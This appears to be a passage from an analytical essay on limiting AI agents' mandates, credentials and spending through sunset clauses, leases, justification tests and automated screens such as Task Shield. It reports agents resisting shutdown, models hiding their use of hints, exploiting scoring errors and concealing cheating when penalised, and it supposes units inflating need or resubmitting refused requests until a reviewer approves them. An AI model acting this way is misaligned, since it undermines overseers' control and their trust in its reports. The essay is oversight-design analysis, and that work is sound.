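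The cap should have made that action harmless. Metoyer calculated that in every layout he sampled, an agent could earn more by finishing the task than by any strategy that didn't finish it. The best policy was to press the reset once or twice and then go to the goal. Yet agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. The agents with the reset behaved almost randomly, so they had not discovered an exploit. The easy satisfaction seems to have kept them from learning anything else.

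These were simple learners in toy worlds, trained with one standard algorithm, and language models may not fail in this way. But the agent learned the task in every run once each press of the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, about a tenth of the largest reward for finishing. The reliability unit also has a reset action if it can edit the record of outages. Instead of penalizing those edits, the firm can prevent them by having a separate monitoring system keep the record, as Google does, and not giving the unit permission to change it.

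## Expiring mandates and sunset clauses

A target limits how much a unit does, but not for how long. Suppose the delivery firm hands its route planning to an outside company that supplies its own compute. The procurement unit now has no useful work, yet it keeps buying 100 credits a month until a manager notices, raises the matter and persuades the others to close it. With a sunset clause, the mandate ends on a set date unless the managers renew it, so the unit closes even if they are too busy or divided to act.

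The sunset clause also changes the effect of one manager's veto. If the firm's three managers act only when they all agree, then without the clause one of them can keep a useless unit open by refusing to close it, whereas with the clause one of them can end a useful unit by refusing to renew it.

Texas law sets end dates for more than a hundred state agencies. In 2025 the legislature considered two bills to continue the Texas Lottery Commission and passed neither, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The agency ended on 1 September, although the legislature had not voted to abolish it. The lottery continued because a separate law moved it to another department and gave it an end date in 2029.

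### Authority, access, funds and resources

The procurement unit has money to spend, access to the suppliers' systems, compute it has already bought, and the authority to buy more. Any of these can outlast the others. For example, if the unit's mandate expires on 31 December, it could still have 240 unused credits, 20 spare servers rented at $20 a month each, $3,000 unspent, and a password for the supplier's website.

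| What has to end | How the managers end it | What happens if they forget |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They let the mandate lapse | The unit keeps buying |
| Access | The supplier rejects the unit's password after 31 December | A unit with no mandate can still place orders |
| Funds | The $3,000 returns to the firm's common account | The next holder of the mandate starts with extra money |
| Resources | They cancel the servers and take over the credits | The firm keeps paying for servers that nobody uses |

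If the expiry ends only the unit's authority, the firm still has the 240 credits and still pays $400 a month for the servers, or $4,800 over the next year. The rental continues until somebody cancels it, and cancelling it was the unit's job. The password also still works, so only the unit's obedience prevents another order.

Regular renewals don't clear the stock either. Without a quota, five one-year mandates in a row leave the firm with the same surplus of credits as one five-year mandate. The managers can prevent this by giving each holding its own end date, no later than the mandate's, and by counting leftover credits against the next year's allowance. They shouldn't leave the clearing up to a successor, which may keep whatever it inherits, as many models did in Menon and colleagues' takeover test. (Funds that expire also bring the year-end spending rush.)

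Under the Texas Sunset Act, an abolished agency keeps its powers for up to a year to conclude its business, and then it must stop and its rules expire. Any unspent and uncommitted money lapses. The state comptroller, or another agency the governor chooses, takes over its property and records. Its contracts and debts remain valid, and the governor names an agency to honour them.

The rule on contracts leaves a loophole. If the procurement unit signs a three-year server contract in December, the firm must keep paying long after the mandate ends, because the supplier did nothing wrong. The managers should therefore require their own signature on any commitment that runs past the mandate's end date. They should also allow the unit less power in its final year than Texas does. A unit that tends to accumulate could buy a lot in a year with full powers, so during its wind-down it should be able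 to cancel commitments and hand over what it holds, but not acquire more.

### Leases and short-lived credentials

In computing, permissions can expire within seconds. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used this to solve a problem with shared files. Several workstations keep copies of a file from a central server, which saves them from fetching it again, but a copy becomes wrong when someone changes the original. A lease gives its holder certain rights over something for a limited time. Here it works as follows:

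1. The server sends a workstation the file and a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time, the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval.
2. For ten seconds, the workstation can use its copy without asking.
3. After that, it has to renew the lease before it uses the copy again.
4. When someone wants to change the file, the server gets approval from every leaseholder or waits for their leases to run out.

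If a workstation crashes, the server waits at most ten seconds. Under a permanent guarantee, it would have to wait indefinitely or violate the guarantee.

Short leases need more renewals, but the renewal traffic falls quickly as the term grows. If a workstation reads a file $R$ times a second and the lease lasts $t$ seconds, one renewal covers an average of $1 + Rt$ reads. The traffic for checking copies is $1/(1+Rt)$ of what it would be if the workstation checked its copy on every read. Gray and Cheriton measured $R = 0.864$ on their system.

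| Lease term | Checking traffic, compared with asking every time |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% |
| 1 second | 54% |
| 10 seconds | 10% |
| 30 seconds | 4% |

Gray and Cheriton estimated that with ten-second leases, the server's total traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so a very short lease would give most of the benefit of a permanent one. This depends on renewal taking little effort, which isn't the case when managers have to think about it. The delivery firm could have software renew the unit's access every hour while the managers renew its mandate once a year, provided that the software stops renewing access when the mandate ends.

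Leases also depend on accurate clocks. A workstation whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that has already expired on the server. The procurement unit's access should therefore end according to the supplier's clock, not the unit's own.

Short-lived credentials apply the same principle to access. Instead of a permanent password, the unit gets a digital token that the supplier's system rejects after an hour. The managers can withdraw access by no longer issuing tokens, without having to track down every copy of a password. Website certificates are also getting shorter lives. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of browser makers and the companies that certify websites' identities, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

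In recent tests, AI agents usually accepted being shut down, but some interfered so they could finish a task, in some cases despite instructions to allow the shutdown. When an agent's token expires, the agent loses the access it granted whether or not it cooperates, as long as it can't issue tokens to itself.

### Payment authorizations that expire

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The published specification is version 0.2, and further standardization is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. AP2 calls its signed authorizations "mandates", but each one permits a purchase rather than imposing a standing duty.

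Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs an *open* authorization in advance, which can limit the merchants, items, quantities, budget and means of payment. Once the agent finds something that fits, it signs a *closed* authorization for that purchase. The merchant and the payment provider check the closed authorization against the open one with ordinary software, not a language model. The open authorization includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it. The protocol treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker.

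AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* recommends the shortest expiry time that will let the agent finish its task, and a sample authorization lasts an hour. But an expiry date is optional for an open authorization, and also in the published format for a closed checkout authorization, so a firm that wants one has to insist on it. The agent also must not submit another purchase under the same open authorization unless it has received a rejection for the last one. Because that rule governs the agent's own conduct, a firm that distrusts its agent would want the payment provider to record which authorizations the agent has used.

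In the delivery firm, a manager could authorize the procurement unit to buy 100 credits from either of two suppliers, for at most $2,000, by six o'clock today. This combines a demand signal, a budget and an expiry time in one document that the unit can't alter. It wouldn't help much if the manager signed a new one every morning without reading it. Only the permission to pay expires, so the unit could still use a one-hour authorization to buy a three-year server contract.

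### The renewal calculation

How long does a useless mandate survive if the managers review it every year? Suppose that each review ends it with probability $p$, independently of earlier reviews. It survives $n$ reviews with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the average number of reviews before it ends is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

The last column assumes that the useless mandate costs the firm $4,800 a year, the price of the 20 spare servers.

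| Chance that a review ends it | Average life | Chance it survives ten reviews | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.1% | $9,600 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 11% | $24,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 60% | $96,000 |

If a mandate is reviewed every $T$ years and each review has probability $p$ of ending it, the mandate lasts $T/p$ years on average. Monthly reviews with a 5% chance of ending the mandate would therefore end it after 20 months on average, compared with 24 months for careful yearly reviews with a 50% chance. This result depends heavily on the reviews being independent. A manager who renewed the mandate in January because nobody had complained will probably renew it in February for the same reason.

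Some useless mandates are also easier to spot than others. If half of them have a 0.9 chance of being caught each year and the other half have a 0.1 chance, the average chance is still 0.5. But the average life is $\tfrac12(1/0.9 + 1/0.1)$, or about 5.6 years instead of two, because the ones that are harder to spot last ten years on average.

Frequent reviews also increase the risk of ending mandates that the firm needs. If managers wrongly end a useful mandate in 2% of reviews, such a mandate lasts an average of 50 years with yearly reviews and just over four years with monthly ones.

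### The record of American sunset laws

William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the 1930s, proposed to President Roosevelt that every agency should end within ten years of its creation. Roosevelt was delighted by the idea but did not act on it. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) traces how the idea returned in the 1970s. The Colorado branch of Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, took it up after failing to reform the state's regulators, and Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. By 1982, 36 states had one.

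States' enthusiasm for sunset laws faded. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, and by 1990 twelve of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. Reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard to save their agencies, few citizens took part, and legislators ended fewer agencies than they had expected. In 2002 McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active laws and 13 whose laws were repealed, suspended or dormant. Another 13 had never passed one, and six were hard to classify, mostly because they had replaced automatic termination with another kind of regular review.

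The number of states with sunset laws depends on the definition. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists only three states that had never had one, because it includes states that attach end dates to individual laws. It also reports the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards and laws under review, or 21%, but 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. The other ten states ended 25 out of 231, or 11%.

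The 11% can't be used as $p$ in the renewal calculation, because many of the boards were presumably useful. If a quarter of the boards were useless and legislators never ended a useful one, reviews ended about 43% of the useless boards. If half were useless, reviews ended 22% of them. Nobody knows the true proportion. Useless agencies also last longer when reviews are further apart. Texas typically renews an agency for 12 years, so a useless agency would last 24 years on average even if each review had a 50% chance of ending it.

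Texas is generally considered one of the more successful states at sunset review. Since 1977 it has carried out 603 reviews, abolishing 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 while moving or merging their functions, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985.

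These estimates come from a body with an interest in the result, and the gains don't come mainly from closing agencies. The largest item in the 2025 total is a plan to place prisoners in rehabilitation programs sooner, which the commission's staff expect to save more than $147 million over five years. The claimed return has also fallen. McMurtry reports $42.50 per dollar for reviews up to 2001, and a Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite put it at $27 for the period to 2009. The methods and starting dates may differ, but one would expect a decline if the early reviews dealt with the most obvious waste.

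Studies that compare states are no more decisive. Baugus and Bose cite Jonathan Waller's finding that states with sunset laws spend slightly less than others, but the difference could be due to chance. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarizes research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, associates the laws with a 27% rise in income per person within ten years. The estimate is implausibly large for a change in how legislators review agencies, shrinks when the researchers exclude states without a good match, and varies widely between states. The gains came mostly in the first review cycles, and the researchers' explanation that agencies had not yet learned how to survive a review is more believable.

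### Surveillance powers that kept coming back

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, giving investigators new surveillance powers. Sixteen sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set a new end date for the other two, which allowed wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another and court orders for business records. Congress extended these two sections again in 2009, 2010, twice in 2011, in 2015 and in 2019. Including the two short extensions and the 2006 renewal, it had now renewed them nine times. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on a tenth renewal, and the powers lapsed.

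The quality of a renewal decision depends on the information behind it. From 2006 the National Security Agency used the business records section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public didn't learn of this until Edward Snowden leaked documents in June 2013, after seven of the nine renewals. Because the powers were due to expire in 2015, opponents of bulk collection then had bargaining power they would otherwise have lacked, and the law that restored the powers also ended the bulk collection.

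The 2020 lapse was also incomplete, because investigators could keep using the expired powers in investigations that had already begun, or for offences committed before the deadline. Similarly, the procurement unit's servers would keep running after it lost the right to rent more.

### Do agencies die without a sunset clause?

Sunset clauses would add little if useless agencies regularly disappeared without them. Two well-known studies of the US federal government seem to disagree about how often agencies end.

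In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman identified 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973. The loss of the other 27 works out to a death rate of roughly a third of one percent a year. By contrast, David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the agencies the federal government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997.

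The main difference is which agencies they counted. Kaufman's had all survived until 1923, some for over a century, so the fragile ones had already gone. He also compared only two dates, so he missed agencies that were created and closed between them, such as one that opened in 1933 and closed in 1945. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his data include the risky early years. He also covered more kinds of agency, including independent ones outside the departments that Kaufman studied.

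Both figures can be right, because many agencies die young and those that survive for decades are hard to remove. Lewis found that agencies were at greater risk when their creators' political opponents came to power, which is different from being at risk when they are useless. A sunset clause is therefore most valuable for an old, well-established unit, which in the delivery firm will be the one whose mandate the managers are least inclined to question.

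### Renewal as a habit

A mandate with a sunset clause becomes permanent if renewal is automatic. Gray and Cheriton describe a similar problem with file leases. A workstation can renew its leases before they expire to avoid a delay the next time it needs a file. But it then keeps renewing them when nobody is using the workstation, and other users have to wait for its approval to change files it doesn't need. An agent that files its own renewal request every December, for busy managers to approve with one click, would likewise keep its mandate after its work was no longer needed.

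Exceptions can also weaken a sunset clause. In Colorado, an advisory committee must justify its existence at its first sunset date, but legislators may then continue it indefinitely without setting another, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. Legislatures can also schedule more reviews than they can seriously carry out, as Alabama's did.

Quandt, who wrote the Archbridge Institute's summary, recommends requiring a positive vote for every renewal, ruling out automatic extensions, and staggering reviews so that each gets proper attention. The delivery firm could review one unit every four months, with a different manager leading each review. Another safeguard, suggested by Gray and Cheriton's system, is to renew a mandate only when someone uses what it provides. If no task has requested compute since the last review, the mandate should lapse. These safeguards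 don't help if units approve one another's renewals, or if the reviewer has no test to apply, which a justification requirement is meant to provide.

People also try to add provisions to a bill that legislators have to pass. The Texas Public Policy Foundation complains that special interests have used the sunset process to enlarge agencies. The foundation campaigns for smaller government, but the mechanism is plausible. The security unit might attach a request for new powers to its renewal, knowing that the managers won't let the whole mandate lapse over one clause. The managers can prevent this by using renewals only to continue or reduce a mandate and deciding any expansion separately.

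### Need exaggerated before a review

A unit that gains from renewal has a reason to look busy as the renewal date approaches. Suppose the security unit reports 10 threats a month from January to October and 40 a month in November and December. Managers who look only at the last quarter see an average of 30 a month, while the average for the year is 15. Using the whole term's records reduces the effect of a late surge, but the surge still raises the monthly average by half, from 10 to 15. It is better to have the independent assessor check a random sample of the reports, including some from before the unit began preparing for its review.

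In Texas, the Sunset Advisory Commission must also take steps to verify the self-evaluation that each agency submits. The commission consults the state auditor, and it can summon witnesses, attend closed meetings and inspect confidential files. It also has to consider whether a less restrictive method would do the agency's job, a question the agency has little reason to raise.

Managers can test whether some duties are still needed by suspending the unit that performs them. If they suspend the procurement unit for a week and no task runs short, that is better evidence about whether the unit is needed than any report. A large buffer could hide a real need for that long, so the trial should outlast the buffer. Suspending the security unit would be reckless, because a week without an attack proves little and an attack during the trial could be disastrous.

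### When protection lapses

Letting mandates expire unless someone renews them assumes that a lapse does less harm than an unnecessary renewal. This is true of Gray and Cheriton's leases, because a workstation whose lease expires only has to request a new one. But if a security agent's mandate lapses, it could leave nobody watching for intruders.

In July 2023, Congress let a law expire that had allowed a US federal agency to inspect security at dangerous chemical plants. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked the bill from passing quickly in the Senate. The agency could no longer inspect more than 3,000 sites or check whether people with access to them were on a terrorist watch list.

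An expiry can also remove protection without anyone deciding to remove it. Before the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, staff had let a certificate expire on a device that inspected network traffic, so encrypted traffic went through unexamined for months. Attackers copied the personal data of about 147 million people. Staff noticed the intrusion soon after they replaced the certificate.

One remedy is to warn the authorizer well in advance and allow one short extension. But if it would be dangerous to go without a unit, the managers' threat to let its mandate lapse is no more credible than a threat to abandon the half-built route planner.

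A fallback makes the threat to let the security mandate expire credible. The managers can separate a short list of essential protections, such as monitoring, backups and urgent software updates, from the unit's other work. If they don't renew the mandate, another agent or an outside contractor takes over the essential list that same day, with no power to add to it. The new login checks, the extra passwords and the unit's authority to demand more all expire. The replacement needs its own credentials and some practice before the deadline, because a fallback that has never run may fail when the firm first depends on it. Keeping it ready also costs money, which is worth spending on security but probably not on procurement, where a lapse means only that the firm uses up its stock of credits.

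## Justifying actions against the parent objective

Managers who decide whether to renew a mandate need a test to apply, and the same test works for a single purchase. Under a justification requirement, the unit has to answer four questions before it acts:

1. Does the action serve the parent objective?
2. Is it needed, given what the firm already has?
3. Is there a cheaper way to get the same result?
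4. Is the gain worth the cost to the whole firm, including costs that fall on other units?

### The third replica

Suppose the reliability unit asks for a third replica of the route planner, which would cost $200 a month. The two existing replicas are each down 1% of the time, and the managers' target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime a month. The managers estimate that a minute of downtime costs the firm $20 in late parcels.

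The request easily passes on the first question, because vans need routes and another replica makes an outage less likely. But the unit could give the same reasons for a fourth replica or a fortieth.

If the replicas fail independently, both are down at once for an average of only 4.3 minutes a month, so the request seems to fail on the second question. The unit replies that they don't fail independently, because both are in one data centre, which loses power for about four hours once a year. That adds an average of 20 minutes a month and makes the planner badly miss its target in the month of the outage, so the firm does need to do something.

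It doesn't need the third replica the unit asked for, though. A third replica in the same building would lose power along with the other two. One in a different building would help, but moving an existing replica there costs only $30 a month and prevents nearly as much downtime.

Once the firm has moved a replica, adding a third could prevent only the remaining 4.3 minutes of downtime a month, worth about $86. The third replica would cost $200 a month and give the security unit another server to patch. The managers should therefore approve the move, which saves about $400 a month for $30, and refuse the third replica. They should reconsider the refusal if a minute of downtime ever costs more than about $47.

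### Why the marginal gain matters

"More compute helps deliveries" is nearly always true, so it rules out nothing. The managers need to know what *this* purchase adds to what the firm already holds. If the firm holds $x$ and the unit requests a further $\Delta$ at a price of $c$ each, the purchase is justified when

$$V(x+\Delta) - V(x) > c\Delta + e,$$

where $V$ is the value to the parent objective and $e$ is the cost to everyone else.

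A unit can avoid this comparison by reporting an average. In the earlier example, each unit of compute cost $20. The first 100 earned the firm $50 each, and any beyond that earned nothing. At 120 units the average return is still about $42, more than twice the price, although the last 20 units were wasted. By that measure, the procurement unit could defend buying up to 250 units. A reviewer can expose the problem by asking at what quantity the unit's argument would no longer justify buying more.

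A reviewer who judges each request separately can also approve redundant work or reject useful work. Suppose that three units each propose a different remedy for the same power cuts, which cost the firm an average of $400 a month. Each remedy costs $250 a month and is worthwhile alone, but together they cost $750 to prevent a $400 loss. Conversely, the reviewer might reject every part of a useful login system because no part works until the rest is in place. The reviewer should compare the three remedies with one another and judge the login system as a whole.

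### How courts review the use of power

UK courts ask similar questions when a public authority restricts someone's rights. Lord Reed set out the usual four-part test for *proportionality* in the UK Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, and the measure must be rationally connected to it. There must be no less intrusive way to achieve the aim without unacceptably compromising it. Finally, the court weighs the harm against the importance of the aim, but only to the extent that the measure will contribute to it, which is a version of the marginal gain.

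Lord Reed set out his test in a dissent, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), but the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed it in 2025, according to Dechert's *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations*. Under his test, a court also judges the aim, whereas the firm's four questions start from an aim its managers have already chosen. The test also combines need and cheaper alternatives in one step, while the firm asks about them separately.

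In Bank Mellat's case, the Treasury had banned the UK financial sector from dealing with the bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. The majority found that the risk the bank posed was no different from that of comparable banks, so singling it out was disproportionate to any benefit the ban could bring. They also objected that ministers had given Parliament a different justification from the one the government argued in court. The delivery firm can guard against this by recording a unit's reasons when the unit makes the request, so that the unit can't replace them with better ones later.

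The Court divided over how much a measure must contribute to its aim in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, to put pressure on Russia. The majority accepted that nobody could easily tell whether any one sanction had an effect. They required only a plausible contribution to the effect of all the sanctions together, and they gave ministers wide latitude because of their expertise in foreign affairs. Lord Leggatt dissented, arguing in a passage quoted by the barrister Mullin (2025) that a measure with no rational connection to the aim can't add anything to a cumulative effect.

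The majority had reasons to be lenient, including the gravity of the war and ministers' constitutional responsibilities. A firm that applied the same standard to its procurement unit would approve almost everything, because any purchase could plausibly contribute to deliveries. Its security unit could also claim expertise that the managers lack. The managers can defer to the unit on how an attack works, but not on whether preventing one is worth the price of a van.

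### Using a power for the wrong purpose

A unit can also misuse its authority without exceeding it. Under the *proper-purpose rule* in UK company law, directors may use a power only for the purpose for which it was given. In *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), another UK Supreme Court case, a board believed that two shareholders, who together held 39% of the shares, were secretly cooperating to take control of the company. The company's rules allowed the board to suspend the votes of shareholders who didn't truthfully disclose who had an interest in their shares. The directors had reasonable cause to think the two shareholders' disclosures were false, and suspended their votes six days before the annual meeting.

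The trial judge found that most of the directors mainly wanted to stop the two shareholders from defeating the board's resolutions. Nobody disputed that the directors honestly thought this was good for the company. The UK Supreme Court still held that the suspension was improper, because the power existed to deal with missing information and not to influence a vote.

The security unit could abuse its powers in the same way. Suppose it may lock any agent out of the firm's systems when it suspects a break-in. It notices a suspicious login by the procurement unit and locks that unit out for the week when managers are dividing next year's budget. The suspicion is reasonable and the lockout is within the rules, but if the security unit's purpose was to silence a rival, it misused its power.

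The rule depends on motives, which courts have to infer. In an earlier case that Lord Sumption discusses in *Eclairs*, directors said they had issued new shares because the company needed money. It did need money, but the need wasn't critical and the company usually borrowed. The judge concluded that the directors mainly wanted to weaken the shareholders who opposed a takeover bid. Similarly, a reviewer can check how urgent a unit's stated need was and whether the unit normally meets that need another way.

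Lord Sumption also proposed a test: whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. Three of the five justices left that test for a future case to consider. It might have changed the outcome, because the trial judge thought the board would almost certainly have suspended the votes anyway, but the company hadn't made that argument in time.

### What the reviewer needs to know, and what review costs

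Unlike the managers, the reliability unit knew about the data centre's power supply. But it couldn't know that a minute of downtime costs $20, that another unit had proposed a remedy for the same power cut, or that the managers planned to outsource route planning next spring. A reviewer needs this wider information more than technical skill. Managers can share some of it by publishing prices, such as the cost of a minute of downtime, and designers can train agents on the costs of the whole system. But a unit that gains from approval still has a reason to skew its figures in favour of approval.

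Reviewing every request can cost more than it saves. Suppose the units make 400 requests a month and each review takes $10 of a manager's time, for a total of $4,000. If 20 of the requests are unjustified and would waste $60 each, the reviews would prevent only $1,200 of waste.

The managers could review only large requests. If 20 of the 400 requests exceed $500, reviewing them costs $200 and covers the most expensive mistakes. Units can avoid review by splitting their orders, so the threshold should apply to each unit's monthly total for a given purpose. Actions that cost nothing, such as deleting a backup, can also do great harm, so the managers should review every irreversible action in advance.

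They could also review a random tenth of the requests, for $400. This would catch only two of the 20 unjustified requests on average and save $120, so it pays only if it changes how the units behave. If a unit gains $g$ from an unjustified request that nobody checks and loses $F$ from one that the managers catch, and they check a fraction $p$, honesty is the better policy when

$$pF \ge (1-p)g.$$

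With $p = 0.1$, the loss has to be at least nine times the gain. The managers can penalize an agent by deducting points from its score or requiring prior approval for everything it does over the next three months. Either penalty works only if the agent responds to it and can't predict which requests the managers will check.

### Automated checks

Software can make a first check of every request. Most of the research on such checks deals with *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed that instead of looking for harmful instructions, a defence should check whether each action contributes to what the user asked for. Their system works in four steps:

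1. A language model extracts the instructions from every message and puts the user's own instructions on a list of tasks.
2. It scores each of the agent's planned actions, and each instruction that arrives from a tool, from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each task on the list.
3. It adds up the scores and flags anything whose total is zero, or very close to it.
4. It blocks flagged tool calls and reminds the agent what the user wanted, so the agent can try again.

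Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.69% of cases. Task Shield cut this to 2.07%, and the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack rose from about 50% to 70%. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, with models from one developer, and acknowledged that an attacker who knew about the defence might get around it.

Task Shield addresses only the first of the four questions, and it is lenient because any contribution is enough. It would have approved the third replica. Adding up the scores makes it even more lenient, since an action slightly relevant to ten tasks can score as much as one essential to a single task.

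Later systems use more specific questions. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a model fill in a short form about each action. The form covers whether the user wants an action at all, how clear the request is, how risky the action is, and whether the details match the request. It also records whether the chosen tool serves the goal directly, is a prerequisite for it, merely supports it, or is misaligned with it. Fixed rules then allow or block the action, so the model never makes that decision itself.

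With Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the success rate of attacks from 26% to zero. But the agent also completed fewer tasks under attack, 50% instead of 62%, and most of the loss came from open-ended work. On shopping tasks, which are the closest to procurement, completion fell from 45% to 9%. Two rival defences completed almost none of the shopping tasks.

Ma and colleagues also submitted each of 50 requests 20 times, unchanged. A model that simply answered "allow" or "deny" gave the same verdict all 20 times for only 32% of the requests. The form and fixed rules raised this to 42%, but the verdict still varied for most requests. A unit could exploit this by resubmitting a refused request until it is approved. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad request one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, a unit that submits it seven times has a 52% chance of approval. A refusal should therefore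 stand unless the unit offers new facts.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) studies honest mistakes rather than attacks, such as an agent sending Daniel $30 when the user asked it to request $30 from him. The paper's system checks whether the tool suits the task, whether every value in the action comes from something in the record, and whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation. Under these checks, the procurement unit would have to show where the number 150 came from when it orders 150 credits. This requirement resembles a demand signal and has the same weakness, because a traceable number can still be inflated.

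Averaged over 11 models, the structured check missed 2.1% of the bad actions on a set consisting mostly of vague requests, while judging each action in one step missed 44.3%. On ordinary office tasks, the figures were 18.7% and 32.4%. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5 judging in one step missed only 2.3% of the bad actions on the office tasks, but it stopped 45% of the runs that had completed the task correctly. With the structured check, it missed 7.4% of the bad actions and stopped 13% of the correct runs.

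Suppose the delivery firm had a screen as accurate as the structured check was on vague requests, where it wrongly stopped 14.5% of good actions. The screen would stop nearly all of the 20 unjustified requests, plus about 55 of the 380 justified ones. The managers would review about 75 requests instead of 400, at a cost of $750, which is less than the $1,200 of waste. But nearly three quarters of the requests they saw would be justified, so they might get into the habit of approving them. The 14.5% figure also comes from only 34 test cases.

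None of these systems looks for a cheaper alternative or weighs the gain against the cost to everyone else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) distinguishes between having a model infer whether an action fits what a person wants and having the person state it through policies and approvals. A model can probably infer that the route planner matters to deliveries, but the managers have to tell it that a minute of downtime costs $20, because it can't infer that from the mandate.

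### Is the stated reason the real one?

A unit may write a persuasive justification that has little to do with why it made the request. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models reveal what influences their answers by asking them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers trained models in settings with an exploitable scoring error, the models learned to exploit it almost every time but rarely mentioned it.

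METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported more encouraging results the same year. When a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used it. An elaborate plan to deceive the managers might therefore show up in written reasoning too. But a procurement unit is more likely to develop a habit of rounding every order up, which needs no written reasoning. Developers have since replaced the models used in both sets of experiments.

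Penalizing an agent for stating bad reasons can make the problem worse. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks, it learned to hide its intention and kept cheating. Managers who reward units for well-argued requests may similarly get better arguments for the same purchases.

Lord Sumption's question about directors is easier to answer for software, because the managers can rerun the decision. They could give copies of the procurement unit the same facts 20 times with a message that its holdings count toward its score, and 20 times without it. If it orders extra compute in 18 of the runs with the message and 6 of the runs without it, the score explains much of the difference, regardless of the written justification. A preference that the model acquired in training would affect both sets of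 runs, so this test can't remove it.

### Can a model judge another model's request?

A reviewing agent can be biased even though it has no career or friendships to protect. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that model judges also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. These experiments used summaries and test answers rather than budget requests, but they suggest that a reviewer built on the same model as the unit may be convinced by the same bad arguments.

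The managers can choose a reviewer from a different developer. They can also give it a standard form, with prices from invoices and usage from the monitoring system, instead of the unit's prose. Task Shield and MetaPermit each used a single model as both agent and guard in their main tests, so their results don't show how much a different reviewer would help. Anthropic tried a manager agent in Project Vend, in which AI agents ran a small shop. That arrangement depends on the manager being willing to refuse.

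### Judging by results

Managers can avoid some of these problems by comparing forecasts with results. Suppose the procurement unit asks for 30 extra credits in December and predicts that deliveries will use them all. In January the managers find that deliveries used five. They can trust the unit's next forecast less without knowing whether it lied or made an honest mistake. A year of such comparisons would also give them better evidence than the unit's own account when its mandate comes up for renewal.

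Good results don't justify every action that came before them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant with access to a microphone. Recording the household might reveal some ingredients and help the assistant suggest recipes, but a request for recipes doesn't authorize the recording. Likewise, the unit could make its deliveries on time for a month and still have made purchases that contributed nothing, or used a server without the owner's permission.

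Results are also slow to appear when the event is rare. Moving the replica is meant to prevent harm from a power cut that happens once a year, so the managers may wait a year for any evidence. Security measures are much harder to judge. Suppose a $3,000 measure would halve the firm's 2% yearly chance of a breach. The firm's chance of going ten years without a breach would be 82% without the measure and 90% with it, so a decade without a breach is very weak evidence that the measure worked. Researchers would have to follow about 2,300 firms with the measure and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in breach rates at the usual 5% significance level.

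If the managers judge the security unit by breaches, they will mostly reward luck. If the unit loses points for a breach that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, it has a strong incentive to request all the protection it can think of.

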